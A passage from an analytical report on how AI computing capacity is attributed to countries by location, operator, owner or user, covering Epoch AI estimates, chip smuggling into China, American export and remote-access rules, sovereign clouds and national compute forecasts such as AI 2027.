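| Domestic, outside China | 10 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
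| Other foreign | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None identified | 53 | 36 | 48 | 25 |

American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the recorded investment. The average American-run project therefore had about four times the recorded investment of the average project run by others. Richardson and colleagues use money as a stand-in for computing capacity, which they could rarely find, and this is surely better than counting a university's machine room and a Microsoft campus equally. But many projects had no published price. If American companies announce their spending more often than others do, that explains part of the difference.

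The largest problem is that more than half of the projects, with 36 per cent of the investment, have no identified operator (bottom row). The American share of investment could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of these projects are American-run, to 84 per cent, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75 per cent. Some operators are missing because the data include planned sites, whose owners may not yet have chosen one.

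The paper also says that foreign companies operated about 53 per cent of the investment value. It appears to reach that figure by counting Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Chinese companies abroad account for only 1 per cent of the value, so the foreign share should be about 49 per cent.

"Operator" covers two different jobs. The study's list of American operators includes Amazon, which rents out its own chips, and Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers who bring their own equipment. Amazon can close a customer's account and give the chips to someone else, whereas Equinix can cut the power but doesn't own the equipment in the racks.

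### From 54 per cent to 76 per cent

Richardson and colleagues go on to combine their result with a location figure. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that 54 per cent of the world's capacity was in the United States. That leaves 46 per cent elsewhere, and American companies run 48 per cent of the projects there by value:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

On this calculation, 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity is either in the United States or under an American operator. Using the 56 per cent figure for AI projects gives a total of about 80 per cent. The example illustrates how far a national share can move when the rule changes, but it is not a measurement, because the two inputs are not compatible.

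Synergy's 54 per cent is a share of capacity in "hyperscale" data centres alone, those of the largest cloud and internet companies. The 48 per cent is a share of money, from a sample that covers many other kinds of site and includes planned data centres, some of which will never be built. About 12 per cent of the projects had already suffered a serious setback, such as a delay or cancellation.

The formula also counts every data centre in the United States as American, including those run by foreign cloud companies. The next table changes one assumption at a time to show how much each matters. The 5 per cent and 30 per cent figures are only examples.

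| Assumption | US share, % |
|---|---|
| As published | 76 |
| Foreign companies run 5 per cent of the capacity in the United States, and it doesn't count as American | 73 |
| Missing Chinese sites mean that American companies run only 30 per cent of foreign capacity | 68 |
| Unidentified operators are American as often as identified ones | 89 |
| All unidentified operators are American | 93 |
| The United States hosts 72 per cent of capacity, as in Epoch AI's trade figures | 85 |

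Every version leaves the United States with about two-thirds or more of the total. The exact figure of 76 per cent deserves little weight.

The 76 per cent figure is also hard to compare with another country's share because it counts any capacity that qualifies by either location or operator. If an analyst applied the same rule to China, a Chinese-run data centre in Virginia would count for both countries. The national shares could then add up to more than 100 per cent, as with full counting of papers.

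### Owner: following the sale of chips

To estimate who owns AI chips, Epoch AI first estimates how many Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, mainly from the revenue that they or their suppliers report. It then divides these chips among buyers, using the sellers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Finally, it converts the chip counts to H100-equivalents.

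Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a simulation many times with different plausible values for the number of chips and each buyer's share. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the range. For Google's own chips, for example, the estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

The order of two companies can be clear even when their ranges overlap. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, all of its large customers probably own more than estimated, and their order may stay the same.

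Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, less than that of any of the largest American owners.

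The 71 per cent is a minimum for the United States because it covers only five companies. Adding xAI's two data centres in Memphis, which had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, would bring the total to about 74 per cent. Other American cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, would add more. Epoch AI doesn't publish a national total, and a significant minority of the chips belong to a mixed group of "other" owners whose nationalities are not listed.

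Epoch AI also uses "ownership" fairly informally. Outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures, but Epoch AI usually credits the chips to the technology company. Like CSET's rule for venture capital funds, this shows who makes the decisions but not whose money is at risk. Epoch AI advises against using its figures for financial analysis.

### Chinese buyers and smuggled chips

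The data combine all buyers from mainland China into one group, whether or not the state owns them. Most are presumably private companies. Epoch AI identifies most of their purchases by the type of chip. Nvidia designed its H800 and H20 chips, and AMD its MI308X, to stay within American limits on exports to China, so nearly all of them went to Chinese companies, as did nearly all of Huawei's Ascend chips.

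The Chinese total leaves out chips smuggled in despite the American limits. These chips are still part of the world total, because somebody bought them from Nvidia, but they appear under the wrong owner. Epoch AI separately estimated the smuggled compute at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The world total at that point was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the official Chinese share of just over 5 per cent was a little over 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips raises the share to between 8 and 9 per cent on the middle estimate, with a range of about 7 to 13 per cent. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites another estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The two estimates can't be compared directly because this one counts chips rather than H100-equivalents, but both are in the hundreds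 of thousands.

Smuggling greatly affects estimates of China's compute but has little effect on the American lead. It may also explain part of the gap between the 5 per cent of compute that Chinese companies own and the 10 per cent located in China according to Epoch AI's trade figures. The trade figures are also more recent and may include chips that the owner data don't track, from Chinese makers other than Huawei.

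### Why 71 and 72 per cent are different facts

The owner data don't record where the chips are, so an American company's chips in Finland or Chile count the same as its chips in Virginia. As of early 2026, Epoch AI considered location outside the scope of the project.

The owner figure (71 per cent with five American companies) and the location figure (72 per cent in the United States) do not necessarily describe the same chips, because the companies may keep some of their chips abroad and other owners may have chips in the United States. If both figures were true on the same date, the share of the world's compute that those companies owned inside the United States could be anywhere from 43 to 71 per cent.

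A time lag also affects the owner figures. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later. Even a short delay matters because the market is growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and 12 million if it was six. Countries that are building fastest have the largest share of chips not yet running, so sales figures slightly overstate their working computing power.

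### User: who has the chips working for them

Chip ownership data are a poor guide to which labs have the most compute, because they count chips that a lab rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the data.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute, in H100-equivalents, five leading developers used for research, training and running their models at the end of 2025.

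| Developer | Estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence differs considerably between labs. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to compute by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips for each year. OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, while its compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt.

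Clues to Anthropic's computing power include an internal OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 gigawatts, reports of Anthropic's cloud bills, and the size of an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses. For Google DeepMind, the main difficulty is working out its share of Google's chips. Google has said that about half of its compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies. The other half supports DeepMind's research, advertising, search and many other uses. The range for DeepMind is wide because nobody outside Google knows how much of each half it uses.

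The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 per cent of the compute in operation if installation took three months, or about half if it took six. The rest went to other AI developers, cloud customers and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Nobody has published an estimate of which countries those users were in, so the user measure has no complete national totals.

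Even for the five, nationality depends on the counting rule. Counting by ultimate parent assigns all their compute to the United States. Counting by the lab's headquarters would assign about 26 per cent of the compute they use to Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, though most of the chips DeepMind uses are probably in the United States and Google owns nearly all of them.

The meaning of "user" is also open to argument. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its cloud customers. Epoch AI believes OpenAI's figures leave out this computing power, and that including it would raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent. OpenAI gets some of the revenue from these chips but can't decide how they are used. One could also define the user as the customer who sends a question to the model, such as a French hospital, which would credit a little of the computing power to France.

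### Renting and owning in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of their compute, but their providers have changed. OpenAI used to depend mainly on Microsoft, and later also on Oracle and CoreWeave. It signed a deal with Google in 2025 and one with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google in April and added CoreWeave.

In the most unusual deal, Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing else had changed since December 2025, counting them as Anthropic's instead of SpaceXAI's would cut SpaceXAI's total by almost half and raise Anthropic's by a quarter.

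Neither the owner data nor any national total would change, because the site, its owner and both labs are American. For the United States, the choice between counting by owner and by user therefore matters mostly for comparing companies. It matters more for a country whose labs rent computing power abroad.

Some labs may also begin to buy their own chips. In early 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's chips that year and that OpenAI was interested in having its own compute. Purchases on that scale would increase the number of chips attributed to labs in ownership data without necessarily giving the labs more compute to use.

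### Chinese companies and compute abroad

Chinese AI companies can get around a shortage of chips at home by renting them in other countries. The Chinese totals above don't include these rented chips. Epoch AI's owner data assign them to the foreign cloud company, its smuggling estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, and the user data cover only five American developers.

There seems to be no published total for this rented capacity, but there is evidence that the practice was common enough to worry the American government. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) describes remote access as a significant gap in the export controls. It attributes the November 2026 rule against remote access largely to a scandal involving Nvidia chips and a company called Megaspeed.

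The only deal with a known price is the $150 million agreement in Indonesia that Moonshot AI dropped because of the rule. OpenAI reportedly spent about a hundred times as much, $16 billion, on cloud compute in 2025. But one cancelled deal is no basis for estimating the total, and several larger deals could exist unreported.

Assigning compute by user could raise China's share considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies rented 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2025. China's total would rise from a little over 1 million to more than 1.5 million, or from about 5 to about 8 per cent of the world's compute, before counting any smuggled chips. Its total would not change if compute were assigned by location, operator or owner.

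Foreign companies also run Chinese models themselves. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, and at least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer its latest model to customers, according to Bresnick. Much of this computing takes place on American-designed chips in American-owned data centres. If "user" means the model's developer, some of that compute counts as Chinese. But DeepSeek can't use those chips to train models, so counting them would exaggerate China's ability to build its next model.

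A lab can train models on rented chips, so the amount of capacity Chinese labs rent is the most important missing number in any estimate of Chinese compute. Without knowing how much they rented before November 2026, nobody can say how much they have lost under the new rule.

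## How export and access rules decide whose compute it is

Statisticians usually use one link between a chip and a country to decide where to count the chip. Governments can act on several links at once, because they are deciding what to allow and don't need national shares that add up to 100 per cent. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access covers chips in Malaysian data centres that belong to Singaporean companies, and whether it restricts them depends partly on who rents the chips.

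### Territory and nationality

International law recognises several grounds for a state to claim authority, and two matter most for data centres. Richardson and colleagues explain that the territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct on its own soil and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects within its territory. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

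Both principles apply to the Malaysian site in the earlier example, where an American cloud company runs chips that belong to a Singaporean firm and rents them to a Chinese lab. Malaysia has a claim because the building is there. The United States, Singapore and China each have a claim over one of the companies. If the site also stored French patients' hospital records, France could have a claim too.

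None of these claims guarantees control. According to Richardson and colleagues, a government's ability to obtain data or restrict the use of the chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Malaysian police can enter the building and switch off the power, but they may not be able to use the machines without the operator's passwords. American officials can't enter the building, but they can threaten the cloud company's business at home until it closes the lab's account. China can forbid the lab to rent, and it stopped the sale of Manus after that company had moved to Singapore, but it has no obvious way to keep the lab's account open.

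The compute operator is often the most useful company for a regulator to have in its jurisdiction, because it can record who rents large amounts of compute, check what labs say they are doing with it, and cut off their access.

### Four tests in the American chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes most American export rules. These rules apply to an item wherever it goes, so they can bind foreign companies operating outside the US. A Singaporean firm that sells a covered chip to another firm inside Malaysia may need American permission. A covered American chip remains covered even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign product, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the November rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

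The United States would struggle to seize a chip in Malaysia, so its power comes mainly from controlling future shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements, and that companies could face temporary export bans. The threat of a ban deters only companies that still want American chips.

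The rules use four tests to decide whether a supplier needs a licence. The countries of greatest concern are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China. The table applies the tests to the Malaysian site.

| Test | Fact that matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | where the chips are going | Malaysia: licence required |
| Headquarters | head office of the company receiving them | Singapore: no licence required for a Malaysian site |
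| Ultimate parent | head office of the company at the top of the ownership chain | depends on who owns the Singaporean firm |
| End use | who will get the computing power, and how much | Chinese lab: licence required |

The destination test already applied to China. The November rule extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

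The headquarters and parent tests cover Chinese companies outside China. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Germany, but not to a German company's. The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, use the same tests (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*).

The new end-use test for data centres applies when a supplier knows that the chips will give a "significant" amount of compute to a company whose head office or ultimate parent is in one of the countries of concern. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's calculation rate multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Malaysian site, with 20,000, has about 26 times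 that amount.

That threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. Running at 40 per cent of their peak rate, 760 H100s would take about fifty years to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4.

A licence is required if the site fails any one of the tests. The bureau may still grant one, and it says it will decide case by case on applications under the new end-use test.

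American ownership has the opposite effect. In the five newly added countries, the destination requirement doesn't apply to chips going to companies with an American head office or ultimate parent, if the exporter files reports. If the American cloud company had bought the Malaysian site's chips itself, its Chinese customer would be the only remaining obstacle. In effect, the United States counts its own companies' data centres in those countries by owner and everyone else's by location.

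Whether a licence is needed also depends on what the chips are used for. The end-use requirement exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which the bureau does not regard as the same kind of threat. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent many chips to choose what its customers see, but its supplier would need a licence if the retailer used them to train a language model.

The rules tie a chip to a country before it is made. A factory making an advanced processor must presume that the processor is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in certain countries. A processor made in Taiwan can therefore face restrictions because of where its designer or the designer's parent is located.

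### Companies half owned by listed ones

The Entity List names foreign organisations that can receive American technology only under licence. A listing normally covers the named company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by organisations on the Entity List, a list of military users or parts of the Treasury's sanctions list.

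Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule adds together direct and indirect stakes, including stakes held by companies restricted only because of who owns them. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are on the Entity List. Alder owns 60 per cent of Cedar, an investment firm that isn't on the list. Cedar and Birch each own part of a cloud company in Singapore, whose other shareholders have no connection to any list.

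| Stake in the cloud company, % | Just above the line | Just below it |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 30 | 30 |
| Birch | 21 | 19 |
| Total that counts | 51 | 49 |
| Restricted by the Affiliates Rule? | yes | no |
| Restricted while the rule is suspended? | no | no |

The rule counts Cedar's entire 30 per cent, as if Alder fully controlled Cedar, because Alder's majority stake makes Cedar itself a restricted company. Someone tracing profits would instead multiply the stakes along the chain, which would give Alder only 18 per cent of the cloud company and make the total in the first column 39 per cent.

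According to the legal blog International Trade Insights (2025), the rule requires a licence if an exporter knows that Birch has a stake in the buyer but can't find out how large it is.

A fixed threshold is easy to apply but measures control poorly. Birch's sale of two percentage points might not change who runs the cloud company. The test also doesn't account for nationality. The cloud company in the second column could still need a licence for another reason, such as moving its head office to Beijing.

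The Affiliates Rule restricted Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its owner, Wingtech, was a Chinese company on the Entity List. Within days, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, partly out of concern about Wingtech's conduct. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, whose managers told staff they could refuse instructions from the Dutch head office. The Netherlands had a strong legal claim over Nexperia, but that did not give it control of the factory.

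The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks. The US suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but four days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), that extended it to 10 January 2027. The US Treasury Secretary had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with China, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risk.

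In December 2026, the 50 per cent rule is still suspended, but it will return in January unless the bureau acts again. The cloud company's status could change then, even if its owners, staff and chips stay the same.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries and companies

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt to sort the world's compute by nationality, but it never took effect. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, a few days before leaving office. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, would have had nearly unrestricted access to chips, and China and other embargoed countries would have had almost none. Most countries, including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, were in between. Each would have been limited to about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

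The rule also classified companies by country. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, one exception was open only to buyers that were located in an allied country and had their head office or ultimate parent in one. A Chinese company's data centre in Germany would not have qualified because of its parent, and a German company's data centre in India would not have qualified because of its location. The exception required both links to be to allied countries, whereas a single link to a country of concern is usually enough for restrictions to apply.

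A cloud company from an allied country could apply for general permission to build in the middle group. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have put up to 70,000 in India, but no more than 250,000 in total outside allied countries.

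In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but the old text remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and dropped its controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster says companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied.

No worldwide ranking of countries has replaced it. The November rule restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states, and added the five countries with a high risk of diversion. India and Switzerland no longer face a national limit. The end-use test applies everywhere, so the main question for a data centre in either country is now who its customers are.

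### Why renting strains export rules

Export rules work best when an item crosses a border or changes owners. But when a lab rents chips, the chips stay where they are and keep the same owner.

In January 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A supplier could therefore need a licence to send a chip to a Chinese lab but not to rent the lab the same chip in a data centre elsewhere. Wiley, a law firm, thinks the November rule narrows the old position but does not completely reverse it. The rule regulates the supply of chips to a data centre based on who will use them, but it does not treat every rental as an export.

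The rule also covers changes of use after the chips arrive, because a data centre's customers may change every month. If a site begins to supply a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so Chinese customers' use at all of them counts towards the same threshold.

The bureau requires data centre operators to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by people in the countries of concern. Analysts face the same problem when they trace patents to an ultimate parent, but an operator that gets it wrong may break the law.

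Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deals are contestable, so part of the dispute may end up in court.

### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the law behind the export rules. This would give the government a firmer legal basis for regulating compute rentals, and a future administration could not withdraw it as easily as it could a rule. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In mid-November, only the House had approved it, judging by International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia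 Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of bills to tighten restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Committee members want to add the group to the annual defence bill. It isn't clear whether the remote-access bill is in the group.

In June, two House members proposed a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said that China should not be able to avoid the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Voluntary reports might reveal suspicious customers, but companies have little reason to report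 customers they profit from.

### Data abroad and "sovereign" clouds

The laws that govern who can demand the data on a chip are separate from the export rules that govern who may use it. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued in court that the warrant did not apply in Ireland. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to comply with a valid order for data in their possession, custody or control, whichever country the data is stored in.

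The Act requires American officials to get a warrant or other legal order before they can obtain data from a provider, which can sometimes challenge the order if it conflicts with foreign law. European data protection law does not recognise a foreign order to transfer personal data unless an international agreement supports it, although it allows some transfers on other grounds. An American company with a data centre in Frankfurt could therefore receive an American order that European law forbids it to obey. Richardson and colleagues point out that China also has laws that cover data its companies hold abroad.

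"Sovereign" clouds are meant to avoid this conflict, but the label covers very different arrangements. The table compares four that a European government might consider. All four use American chips in a European data centre.

| Arrangement | American parent? | American cloud software? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American cloud | yes | yes |
| Separate European cloud owned by an American company | yes | yes |
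| European-owned cloud with licensed American software | no | yes |
| European-owned cloud with its own software | no | no |

The second arrangement can keep data and staff in Europe, but the parent may still control its subsidiary enough for an American order to reach the data. In 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. The third and fourth arrangements remove the parent, though a European provider that does business in the United States can still come under the CLOUD Act. In the third, the supplier might also stop updating the software.

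SecNumCloud, France's strictest security label for cloud services, bars shareholders based outside the European Union from holding more than 24 per cent of a provider individually or 39 per cent together. The American 50 per cent rule applies to majority ownership, while the French limits also exclude large minority shareholders from outside the EU. A provider with one American shareholder at 30 per cent would not qualify for the French label, although most ownership statistics would count it as French.

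*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between several kinds of sovereignty, including a state's control over what crosses its borders and its exclusion of outsiders from authority inside them. An American-owned cloud that keeps all its data in Germany may satisfy the first but not the second. Yew, Creasey and colleagues, who wrote the paper, warn that companies selling "sovereign" products can choose the definition that suits them.

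### Does a foreign-run data centre belong to its host?

India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI plan both treat local data centres as a way to protect national interests, with good reason. The host country can tax and inspect the site, and its courts can give orders to the people who work there. Local companies can rent modern chips under local law, and some of their engineers will learn to run large systems. The chips would also stay in the country if borders closed. Many countries can't afford to build a large AI data centre alone. If a standard excluded foreign-run sites, these countries could meet it only by having far less compute.

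The host country also supplies much of the water and power that the chips need. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates that a cluster of 1,024 chips in the United Arab Emirates could use 34 million litres of water a year for cooling. The planned Stargate UAE campus could need up to 5 gigawatts of power, more than two and a half times the capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. A government that supplies this much electricity has some influence over the companies that depend on it.

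The foreign operator, however, can lock the host country out and may have to obey its own government. Switching to an operator from another power is often difficult. In Richardson and colleagues' data, 26 countries had investment linked to American operators but not Chinese ones, eight had the reverse, and only five had both. Most projects also lacked full independence, since 537 of the 775 involved another country's government or companies.

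Seizing the site would give a country a share of the world's compute that soon shrank. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3 times a year, a country that seized 2 per cent of it and could buy no more chips would have about 0.6 per cent after one year and less than 0.2 per cent after two. Yew and colleagues compare AI companies that sell sovereignty to the foreign oil companies that ran much of the Middle East's production in the twentieth century. The comparison is useful for thinking about who sets the terms, but a nationalised oil field could produce for decades, while a data centre soon needs new chips, which the United States can refuse to license.

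A foreign-run data centre should therefore count towards what a country can do with AI today, but much less towards its frontier capability. How much less depends on what would happen if the operator left. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology such projects transfer. This would distinguish sites where local engineers can run and repair the whole system from those where they only maintain the building.

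## How attribution changes forecasts of national AI power

Governments restrict chip exports partly because they expect this to keep a rival's AI behind their own. Judging whether it will work takes a forecast, and most forecasts of national AI power begin with compute. The forecaster usually takes four steps:

1. estimate the world's AI compute and the country's share of it;
2. adjust for the quality of the chips and the efficiency of the labs' methods, since a lab with better methods needs less compute to train an equally strong model;
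3. divide the country's compute among its projects, because one lab usually trains each model;
4. infer how strong the best project's models will be, or how long after the leader it will reach the same level.

Every step in forecasting a country's AI power requires a decision about nationality. A country's share of compute depends on whether the forecaster credits chips by location, operator, owner or user. Adjusting for efficiency means estimating a separate skill level for each country, although researchers and published methods cross borders. Dividing compute among projects means deciding whether Google DeepMind is British or American. Checking the forecast against real models requires a rule for assigning those models to countries.

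The quantities are multiplied together, so if the estimate of a country's share is twice what it should be, the estimate of its best project's compute will be too, unless another error cancels the first.

### Three forecasts and their rules

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI systems take over most AI research by the end of 2027. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates that China's four largest technology companies owned 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, and that China's share was 14 per cent when compute was counted by user.

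The difference comes from Dean's assumption that China used about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, because much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. The same assumption would give China a 10.5 per cent share when applied to his ownership shares for 2027. He forecasts about 13 per cent, which would require China to rely on foreign owners even more than before.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in AI, uses different rules to calculate different countries' shares of compute. The European figure comes from a list of data centres in Europe, whoever owns them, and the figure for most other countries also relies on announced sites. The Chinese figure starts from Epoch AI's data on chip owners, and the US figure is the remainder.

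| Forecast | Rule | United States, % | China, % | Elsewhere, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, for the end of 2027 | owner | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| AI 2027, for the end of 2027 | user | 76 | 13 | 11 |
| Europe 2031, for 2031 | mixed | 69 | 15 | 16 |

Mixing attribution rules can count a chip twice or credit it to the wrong country. If a Chinese company owns chips in Malaysia, they can count toward China's share by ownership and Malaysia's by location. This lowers the American share when it is calculated as what remains after subtracting other countries' shares. Smuggled chips, which the ownership data miss, would currently be counted in that American remainder.

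The forecasters count an American company's data centre in Frankfurt as European. Much of the compute they credit to Europe may therefore belong to American companies, which weakens their argument that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a good deal of compute. They predict that France, Norway and Germany will be Europe's largest "compute owners" in 2031, but they base this on where companies plan to build.

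Europe 2031 also measures compute in gigawatts of electrical power. Chinese chips do less work per watt, so China has about 11.5 per cent of today's total in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. The forecasters acknowledge this and prefer gigawatts because officials need gigawatt figures to plan power grids. If the efficiency gap stayed the same, China's forecast 15 per cent share of gigawatts in 2031 would be about 7 per cent in H100-equivalents.

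The AI Futures Project put 87 per cent of the world's compute in the United States in 2026, 11 per cent in China and 2 per cent everywhere else. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* objects that this places all Western compute in the United States. Customs data from Epoch AI support the objection, since about 18 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 went to neither country. The 87 per cent is more believable as the share that American companies own.

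In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI credits compute to the company that designed the chip. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

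Those percentages help show how far China could replace American chips, but they are not national shares of compute. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Chinese companies use its chips too, both legally and illegally. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 amount to three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

Huawei's chips also contain parts from several countries. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026, only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use a slower type that Chinese firms could supply.

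### How the AI 2027 forecast held up

Dean's forecast is the only one of the three old enough to check. Most of the later figures come from Epoch AI. The 2026 spending figure is Epoch AI's report of what OpenAI's president testified the company would spend.

| Quantity | Forecast in April 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million |
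| Leading lab's compute, late 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading lab's spending on compute, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Leading lab's spending on compute, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Chips made in 2026 | 25 million, all makers | 23 million, Nvidia alone |
| Share of Chinese owners, end of 2025 | 8 to 9 per cent, four companies | just over 5 per cent, all companies |

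The forecasts for the leading lab were very accurate, especially for 2025. Dean seems to have underestimated chip production in 2026. If Nvidia still has the 60 per cent market share that he estimated for 2024, all chipmakers together will produce about 38 million H100-equivalents, 50 per cent more than he expected.

Dean's forecast of the Chinese share was too high for the four companies he had in mind. Adding smuggled chips to the later figure raises it to between 8 and 9 per cent. This matches his forecast only by coincidence, because he expected smuggled chips held by others in China to add to the four companies' share.

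The later steps of the chain have been less accurate. Dean expected the leading lab to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 and GPT-5, two of that summer's strongest models, used a half and a fifteenth of that compute respectively, though both estimates are speculative.

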